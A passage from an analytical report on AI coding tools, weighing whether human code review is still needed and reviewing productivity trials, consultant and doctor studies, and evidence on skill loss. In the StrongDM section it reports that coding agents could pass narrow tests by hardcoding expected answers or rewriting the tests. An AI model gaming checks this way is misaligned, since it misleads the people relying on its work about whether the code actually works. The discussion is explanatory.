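The AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories, whose code is like that of most companies. This was partly because more of the bugs were impossible to see without knowing the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues also found that people were better than AI at spotting maintainability problems and worse at spotting severe bugs. A company that replaces people with AI reviewers may therefore have fewer incidents at first, while its code gradually becomes harder to change.

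### A team that ships code nobody has read

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling who can access other systems, set up a three-person team in July 2025 to find out how far it could get without writing code by hand. The company's co-founder sets out the team's rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), including "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

The team replaced reading code with testing it, but ordinary tests were too easy to cheat. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned the expected answer or by rewriting the test. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often stored them where the coding agents couldn't see them. Another AI judged what share of the attempts would have satisfied the user. The agents also built working copies of outside services such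 as Slack and Google Docs, so the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services.

McCarthy argues that this has become possible because newer models tend to correct their mistakes during long tasks instead of piling them up. The article gives no figures for defects or incidents, so readers can't tell whether the method works better than review.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the team and is impressed by the copied services. But he asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests, and he is surprised to see security software built this way. He also questions the team's recommendation to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, or about $20,000 a month. The company that doubled its output was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool.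 Heavy testing may save reviewers' time, but at the StrongDM team's recommended spending, it could cost more than the reviewers.

Legal critics are more concerned with responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that regulation isn't ready for it.

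The programmer and author Robert C. Martin said in July 2026 that he didn't read the code his agents wrote, because skipping this was the only way to benefit from their speed, and that he relied on many kinds of tests instead. Seemann (2026) takes this argument seriously in *Releasing AI-generated software*, though he notes that Martin has since walked back his use of this system. Seemann argues that reading never caught every bug, so AI-run development only has to do better than people did, and he sees no fundamental barrier to that. He expects difficulty when a serious bug leads to a court case, where the court can punish the person who signed off the release but not the AI.

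### What tests and reverts miss

The case for accepting code without reading it depends on what automated tests can detect. In March 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of AI-written changes that had passed such tests. The changes were attempts to fix real problems in open-source projects, drawn from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them.

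The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This figure allows for disagreement among maintainers. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them, so METR scored the AI against 68% instead of 100%.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Behavioural tests could catch the first two faults if somebody thought of the right ones, but they can't show whether the next programmer will understand the code.

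The five models in the study date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so even the newest is more than a year old. Each had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The result is a poor guide to how often today's AI would fail, but it shows that code can pass tests and still not be fit to merge.

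Reverts can miss the same kinds of fault. Suppose an agent writes a function for calculating tax because it hasn't noticed that the company already has one. Both work, so nobody undoes the change. A year later the tax rules change, an engineer updates one function, and some customers get the wrong bill. The repair would probably appear in the records as an ordinary bug fix, long after the two-week window had closed.

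Developers report problems of this sort. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. Among those who could compare the present with the time before AI, 39% said they now saw more code that duplicated the company's existing code, and 26% said they saw less. Similarly, 49% said they saw more changes that the author couldn't explain, and 26% said they saw fewer. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the immediate problem but disrupted how almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix.

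The survey doesn't support every fear about AI-written code. Developers reported seeing repeated mistakes less often than before, and they were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase. At most 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

How much the slow harms matter depends partly on who will change the code later. If agents make nearly all the changes, a style that annoys human maintainers may do little damage. But agents also learn from existing code, and one developer told Newman and colleagues that agents copy its bad patterns. Poor code could therefore slow agents as well as people.

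### When the same AI writes and reviews

An AI that reviews its own code can repeat the misunderstanding it had when writing it, just as it can when it writes its own tests. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about this practice.

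Most respondents (82%) said developers in their organisations still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood it as well as human-written code, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

CodeRabbit lets most low-risk changes go out without human review. Its chief executive told Kerner that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Anyone who releases risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review all their later changes until their record improves. This gives engineers a reason to judge risk honestly, if the company can trace defects to the changes that caused them.

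Few companies could copy that rule now. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, and 24% said theirs do not measure code review at all. Most would therefore have no direct way to tell if thinner review were doing harm.

### Measurements that would settle the question

A company could test whether human review is dispensable by taking changes that have passed automated review, sending a random half to a person for careful reading, and merging the rest. Random selection matters because reviewers tend to read risky changes more closely, which can make careful review appear to cause problems.

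The company would then trace every serious defect back to the change that introduced it, no matter who repaired it or when. Reverts in the first two weeks would be only a small part of the record. The company would also count the hours people spent on repairs, since one fault that takes a week to find can outweigh 20 that take five minutes each.

If 1% of the changes that pass automated review contain a serious defect, and careful reading would catch half of them, a trial would need about 4,700 pull requests in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The company that doubled its output averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month over the study, so it could enrol enough within two months, though the defects would take much longer to surface.

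The same trial would show how many hours of work a serious defect must waste for careful review to break even. If a review takes half an hour and prevents a serious defect in one change out of 200, the break-even point is 100 hours per defect, ignoring any other benefits of review.

Maintainability and understanding need a different comparison, because an engineer who reviews one change learns something about the code around it. The company would have to keep careful review in some parts of its software and drop it in others, again chosen at random. After a year, it could time engineers making similar changes in both groups and ask them to explain why the existing code works as it does. It should also time coding agents on the same tasks. If engineers and agents each did as well in the parts without careful review as in the others, and defects hadn't risen, the company could safely stop reading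 that kind of code. If reverts stayed flat but later changes took longer wherever people had stopped reading, the slower work in the second year would offset part of the speed-up measured in the first.

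## Whether people who check AI work still save time

Company records like those Chen and Stratton analysed can't show whether developers who read every line an AI writes still save time, because the records combine their work with that of colleagues who check less. Experiments that time people with and without AI provide better evidence, and a few also recorded how closely people checked.

### Sixteen developers who mostly read everything

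The best-known of these experiments is now dated because the AI it tested is about two years old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a study conducted for METR in the first half of 2025 with 16 programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years.

The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing bugs. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

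Developers in the experiment reported how long they worked on each change before a colleague reviewed it, and how long they spent on fixes afterwards. Their projects have strict standards, so the code had to be good whether or not AI had helped write it. The experiment therefore compares the total time needed to produce acceptable code with and without AI, including checking and repair.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so the programmers worked at 0.84 times their speed without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

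To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, people spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output, or doing nothing visible on screen. On the 44 AI tasks with usable recordings, reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took about 4%.

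For a task that would take 100 minutes by hand, people using AI took about 119 minutes, including roughly 11 spent reviewing and cleaning up and five spent waiting. Without the review, cleanup and waiting, the task would still have taken about 103 minutes, so careful review explains at most part of the slowdown. These shares are rough because the recordings cover only a third of the AI tasks, and because people also check code by running it, which the researchers labelled as testing rather than review.

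Much of the remaining loss probably came from drafts that people threw away. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and wrote the code by hand. All of the programmers said they had to modify even the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

Three-quarters of the trial's participants said they read every line the AI wrote, so the trial is mainly evidence about careful users. That habit isn't unusual among professionals. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* found that experienced developers plan before they let an agent write code and check everything it produces.

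The projects were also difficult for AI because they averaged more than a million lines of code and the programmers knew many things about them that nobody had written down. AI slowed the programmers more on familiar kinds of task, and it did not slow them on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of their time. One programmer who had never used a particular Git feature estimated that AI saved him three hours on it. These comparisons rest on few tasks, but they suggest that a careful user can do better by choosing when to use AI.

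The trial didn't count the time colleagues spent reviewing the changes. When people could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected size of the task, so reviewers may have had more to read. If they did, AI increased the total time spent on the project by more than 19%.

### What the 19% average leaves open

Lijo re-analysed METR's public data on 246 tasks and found that they also support an estimated slowdown of 24%. METR's 19% figure describes the proportional change on a typical task, so doubling the time for a ten-minute task counts as much as doubling it for a five-hour one. The 24% figure compares total hours, which matter more to an employer who pays by the hour. The two figures differ mainly because task times varied more with AI, and a few very slow tasks add a lot to the total.

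The raw difference in average time was 34%. By chance, the tasks on which people could use AI were expected to take longer by hand, at 116 minutes compared with 106. Both of the lower figures correct for this.

With only 16 programmers, the margin of error also depends on how it is calculated. Lijo used a method designed for small groups and got a range from 0.2% faster to 42% slower on a typical task, so the slowdown is likely but not certain, even for these people and these tools. After a colleague's review, programmers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on fixes when they had used AI and 9.7 minutes when they hadn't. This difference could also be due to chance.

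Lijo finds that AI may have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. The range is wide because each task was done only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Suppose half the tasks done with AI took one hour and half took two, and the same was true of the tasks done without it. The averages would be the same whether AI made no difference to any task or halved the time on every long task and doubled it on every short one, in which case it helped on half of them.

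*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what another trial of the same tools might have found. If the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, a second trial could plausibly have found that AI users took anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The width of that range comes from data on other fields, because a single trial can't show how much its result would vary elsewhere. The estimated chance that AI slowed people down on average is 66% to 79%. Although the wide range relies on data from other fields, it is a good reason not to treat the 19% slowdown as the general effect of using AI carefully, even in early 2025.

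### A follow-up that many developers avoided

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, after programmers had started using agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original programmers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks.

In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the 95% intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

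METR warns that the data are unreliable, mainly because programmers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, three would take one hour each and the other seven would take nine hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If she leaves the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 10%.

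METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. Two other problems would also make the measured speed-up too small. Pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI. Some people also failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and if they gave up on the slowest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was.

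Other problems could make the estimates too high or too low. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they used AI. If they wrote fewer tests or accepted worse code with AI, part of the time they saved came from lower quality. The measured speed-up may therefore be too low and still overstate the net benefit.

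*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where people had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. For the programmer whom AI helped most, it was about 25%. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the relevant tasks and people were missing from the data and that AI would have helped them about as much as the best cases in the sample. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

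If the 18% saving is right, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 82 with it. If reviewing and cleaning up still took 9% of that time, or about seven minutes, the programmer could spend more than three times as long on that work before losing the whole gain. But METR published no breakdown of time for the second experiment, and people who let agents write more code may already have been spending longer on review.

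### What people report about themselves

Surveys may reach people who won't work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

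AI can speed up work more than it increases the work's value, because people start doing tasks that weren't worth the effort before. For example, a researcher can use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand. If she would never have built it by hand, AI didn't save her those hours, and the dashboard may matter little to her project.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents had to imagine how they would have worked without AI, and the programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged this by about 40 percentage points. The survey's respondents also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Tasks in METR's first trial, most of which date from February and March of that year, took longer with AI. The two groups did different work, and value isn't the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason for caution.

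METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more accurate or just more pessimistic. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who put the gain at ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. It could see public results from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR also asked about review practices, but its report doesn't compare the gains of people who check carefully with those of people who don't, so the threefold figure could describe either group.

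### When a test or a score does most of the checking

AI saves the most time in experiments where people can quickly check whether the work is right. In a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot by Peng and colleagues, programmers had to write a simple web server that passed a set of automated tests. As Becker and colleagues point out, the programmers could see the tests, and such servers are probably common in the data that AI models learn from. Those with Copilot took 56% less time. They also succeeded slightly more often, although that difference could be due to chance.

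*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts that result with METR's slowdown and argues that gains aren't net gains if they increase the time people spend on oversight. This is too strict, since the analyst who spent 28 minutes checking a brief still saved almost an hour. But review time should be counted, and a trial that uses tests to check the work will usually leave most of it out.

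The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives everyone the same task, so participants cannot keep the tasks that AI does best out of the study. In this pilot, published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

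Everyone in the pilot had AI, so the pilot measures the improvement from one model to another, not the gain over working by hand. The task also suits AI unusually well, because people can judge much of a change by timing the program. Someone reviewing a legal memo or a change to a payment system has no such measurement.

Results were much less favourable in a study of engineers working with industrial robots, where an expert judged the work. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed four engineers at a small company on two days, eight weeks apart. Each engineer did six kinds of task once with an AI agent and once without. The tasks were typical of their daily work, such as adapting an old program, finding planted errors or reversing a robot's path. The team's leader set the tasks and assessed whether the solutions worked and followed the company's standards.

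The agent did not make the engineers faster or better at producing working programs. The one exception was highly repetitive code, such as routines for moving a robot between every pair of positions in a set. Such code is tedious to write by hand and easy to get slightly wrong. The engineers delegated everything to the agent, including trivial changes that might have been quicker to make by hand. They also missed the visual simulation they normally use to check how a robot moves.

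The engineers got better results with the agent on the second day, especially in following the company's standards. They had more practice by then, but the researchers had also changed the agent's set-up, so it isn't clear which helped. Experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots.

The company couldn't send its customers' code to an outside service, so the agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, which fit on the company's single AI chip but is far weaker than today's best models. The study had only four engineers, so it can't support general conclusions. It is still a useful warning to firms with similar restrictions that expert engineers with a weak model and little practice may save no time if they check its work.

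### Consultants, writers and doctors

The most informative experiment outside software gave consultants GPT-4, and Lijo used its results to calculate a break-even point of about 49 minutes per wrong answer. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested the consultants on work that GPT-4 did well and on a similar-looking problem that it did badly. GPT-4 is now far out of date. Although the study only recently appeared in a journal, its first version dates from September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

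Consultants who used GPT-4 on work that suited it took 25% less time and scored at least 30% higher for quality than those who worked without it. On a problem that did not suit GPT-4, those who used it were also faster, but they were right 19 percentage points less often on average.

| Consultants on the unsuitable problem | Average time | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
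| With GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| With GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

Consultants who received the prompting overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those who had only GPT-4, but they were wrong more often, seemingly because of the overview. Perhaps learning to prompt made them more confident in the answers, but the reason isn't clear from the times and scores.

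Consultants using GPT-4 saved 25% of their time on the work it did well and 18% to 30% on the problem it did badly, so a manager could not have used time savings alone to tell which work it did badly. The consultants decided for themselves how much to check. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, but Lijo notes that even people who knew its error rate might have checked little, because a wrong answer in an experiment has few consequences.

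Lijo also summarises other experiments that measured both time and quality. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that people completed writing tasks in 40% less time with AI and got 18% higher grades. In a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), less skilled workers resolved 30% more problems per hour with AI, and their quality rose. The most skilled workers gained little or no speed, and their quality fell slightly. As with METR's programmers, AI seems to have helped less when people were already good at the job.

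Goh and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who used AI took 119 seconds longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning, the opposite of the consultants' result on the problem unsuited to AI. At that rate, 30 cases would take about an hour longer. The better reasoning may be worth the extra hour, but the doctors didn't save time. Because the study scored reasoning and didn't count errors, it doesn't show how much harm a mistake would have to cause to justify the extra time.

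### When a person and an AI do worse together

All of this assumes that checking an AI's work improves it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by pooling more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If results follow a bell curve, the average combined result would beat about 41% of the better partner's results, compared with 50% if they were equal. Working together improved on both partners' results where people did better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse where the AI did better.

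Losses of that kind also appeared in the hiring experiment, where recruiters were right less often than the better AI that advised them. But a person working with AI may do better than they would alone, even if they do worse than the AI alone. Someone who normally works without AI can gain from using it even where the average is negative.

The experiments are also a poor match for current work. Margondai and colleagues note that most of them took place before the best language models existed, and that they often used simple systems that sorted cases into categories. The results varied enormously, and about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

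*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis with AI agents that find the studies, extract the numbers and update the results as new research appears. Among experiments that also tested AI alone, the shortfall is 0.35 standard deviations, somewhat larger than before, so newer studies haven't reversed the finding. Both analyses measure the quality of the work, so neither shows whether working together saved time.

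### Which results survive careful checking

| Study | Who checked | How thoroughly | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, programmers | The programmer, then a colleague | 75% said they read every AI-written line | 19% more | About the same |
| METR, follow-up | The programmer | Not measured | 18% less for returning programmers, 4% less for new ones | Not measured, though some reported differences |
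| Peng and colleagues, Copilot | Automated tests | Tests covered the set task | 56% less | No clear change |
| Fares and Herbold, robot engineers | The engineer, with the team leader assessing the result | Up to the engineer | No saving, except on repetitive code | Programs worked no better, with the same exception |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, suitable work | The consultant | Up to the consultant | 25% less | At least 30% higher |
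| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, unsuitable problem | The consultant | Up to the consultant | 18% to 30% less | 14 to 25 points fewer right answers |
| Noy and Zhang, writing | The writer | Up to the writer | 40% less | 18% higher |
| Goh and colleagues, doctors | The doctor | Up to the doctor | About two minutes more per case | 6.5% higher |

Only the first study recorded both close reading and the total time needed to produce acceptable work, and it found that people lost time. The experiments on writing and on consulting tasks suited to AI show a real gain, because graders judged the finished work to be better, but they don't show that the gain would remain if everyone had to check every line. The best evidence of a saving with careful checking comes from breast screening, where a radiologist read every scan and the total number of readings fell by 44%.

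Programmers who check AI work now seem more likely to save time than lose it. The follow-up estimated speed-ups of 1.04 and 1.22 with the tools of late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Multiplying those speed-ups by the 1.8 from METR's latest pilot would suggest that people now work about twice as fast. That is only a guess, because the pilot used a single task that was easy to score, and Opus 4.6 is newer than most of the tools in the follow-up. A doubling would still be well below the maximum of about 3.6 that OpenAI's GDPval figures imply when an expert reviews every draft.

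None of the studies in the table assigned some people to check everything and others to skim. The programmers who lost time and the consultants who saved it used different AI for different work, so their results can't show how much time checking added. A better experiment would have three groups: one working without AI, one using AI as they normally would, and one using AI but checking all of its output. Comparing the last two would show how much time careful checking adds, and comparing the first and last would show whether people who check everything still save time.

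Such an experiment would have to be large. Lijo estimates that METR's first trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 25%, and that detecting one of 10% would take about 1,350 tasks instead of 246. Programmers in that trial spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up, so a study of the same size would probably not detect the time that careful checking adds.

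## What engagement preserves: skill and understanding

An experiment that times one task measures how long people spend checking, but not what they learn from it. People who work through an AI draft today may check similar drafts faster next year, while those who stop practising may get slower and may no longer be able to do the job when the AI can't.

### How lost practice makes review slower

For a person who reviews AI-drafted reports, the loss could build up like this:

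1. The AI writes the drafts, so she writes fewer reports herself.
2. With less practice, she forgets how the figures fit together and where such reports usually go wrong.
3. She needs more time to find and repair each error, or she finds fewer of them.
4. Careful review now takes longer, so she is more tempted to skim, which gives her even less practice.

The report in the earlier example takes 120 minutes to write from scratch, or six minutes to draft with AI and 24 to check. If 30% of drafts are faulty and each takes another 60 minutes to repair, the average with AI is 48 minutes. One reviewer always works this way. Her colleague writes one report in ten from scratch to stay in practice, which raises his average to 55.2 minutes.

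Now suppose that the first reviewer gets 10% slower at checking and repairing every year, while her colleague stays as fast as he was.

| Year | No practice: minutes per report that year | No practice: average since year 1 | One report in ten by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 55.2 |
| 2 | 52.2 | 50.1 | 55.2 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 61.9 | 54.7 | 55.2 |
| 5 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 55.2 |

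The colleague is faster from the third year, but he doesn't make up the time he spent practising until the fifth. An employer whose staff leave after three years would never get that time back.

The result depends heavily on the invented 10% figure. At 5% a year, the colleague would need eight years to catch up. A better AI would also delay the crossover. If the share of faulty drafts halved every year, the reviewer without practice would still be ahead after five years, averaging about 43 minutes compared with 45. The example counts only time, though, and a reviewer who loses skill would probably also miss more errors.

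It also assumes that checking and repairing drafts don't keep a person in practice. Several experiments offer evidence on that.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4o chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then, without AI, took a quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

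The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, the AI group learned much less and saved little or no time.

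The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. People without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out the causes themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably why the group without AI learned more.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

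| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
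| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last group took 4.5 minutes longer than the people who handed everything over to the AI, and scored more than twice as high. But this compares only two people with four, and people chose how to use the AI, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. More time with the AI didn't guarantee learning, since the slowest group had the lowest score.

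Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember after a few months at work. They also didn't need to know Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, because agents require even less participation.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code or adapt the examples themselves. Afterwards, the students answered questions about how their own code worked.

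The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately than the chatbot users, but they understood their code much less. The gap in understanding was more than 0.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user understood their code better than roughly 79% of the agent users did.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the limited chatbot. The former agent users did about as well as the others. They started with better code, but their weaker understanding of it seems to have offset most of that advantage. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse.

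Careful review preserved some understanding, but apparently not all of it. Seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for six who let changes through automatically. The students who reviewed each file had also done better on a test of background knowledge, so the difference in review may not explain the whole gap. Even these students understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

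A smaller study, *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), found no loss of understanding. Fifteen graduate students added two features to an unfamiliar sports application, the first without Copilot and the second with it. With Copilot, they worked faster and passed more tests, and they understood the application about as well as before. However, they had already spent half an hour in the code when they began using Copilot, and that head start could have hidden a loss. After writing something, the students who understood the code best went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as the rest.

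### Students with a plain tutor and a guarded one

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a much larger trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had either an ordinary GPT-4 chat assistant or a guarded version that teachers had helped to design, which gave hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without help.

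During practice, students with the ordinary assistant did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the guarded version did 127% better. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. The safeguards largely prevented this harm, but despite its lead in practice, the guarded group didn't clearly outperform the students without AI on the exam.

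A company that judges trainees only by their AI-assisted work could therefore mistake the ones who have learned less for the better ones.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more with AI. In supervised sessions, undergraduates read up on an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and still had the advantage a week later. The two groups' essays were about equally good.

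The two results may both be right. Contractor and Reyes tested facts and concepts, which people can learn by reading a good explanation. People mostly learn to solve maths problems or find bugs by doing it themselves, and an AI that does it for them takes away the practice. But the students and lessons also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments repeatedly find that people do better with AI while their unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending on how the AI works with them. It doesn't conclude that AI is eroding skill across the workforce. Company records show what people produce with AI, but not what they could do without it.

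### Doctors working without AI again

Keeping a skill is a different problem from learning one, and the best-known evidence on it comes from colonoscopy. Some clinics use an AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on some days (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

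In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. The mix of patients did change. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but the later patients may have differed in other ways.

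Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. It is also unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' skill had fallen so far that AI only partly made up for it. But this drop is another reason for doubt, because detection would have fallen both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

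Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table below shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

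| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth. That rules out a loss as large as the 31% that Budzyń and colleagues estimated, though the two studies measured different things. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so two years of practice could have hidden a loss from using AI.

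Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), compared 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but points out that the data come from one centre and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI.

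The evidence that experienced people lose skill is therefore weaker than the evidence that learners fail to gain it. None of these studies followed doctors who used AI for every patient for years, although many programmers now use AI that consistently.

### What a team knows about its code

Most reviews in Chen and Stratton's data came from people who already knew the code. From this, Woodruff concludes that a company's capacity to review code depends on how many people understand each part of its software.

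Suppose three engineers understand a company's payment system and each can review changes to it for two hours a day. If one of them leaves every year and nobody else learns the system, the company's review capacity falls from six hours a day to two after two years.

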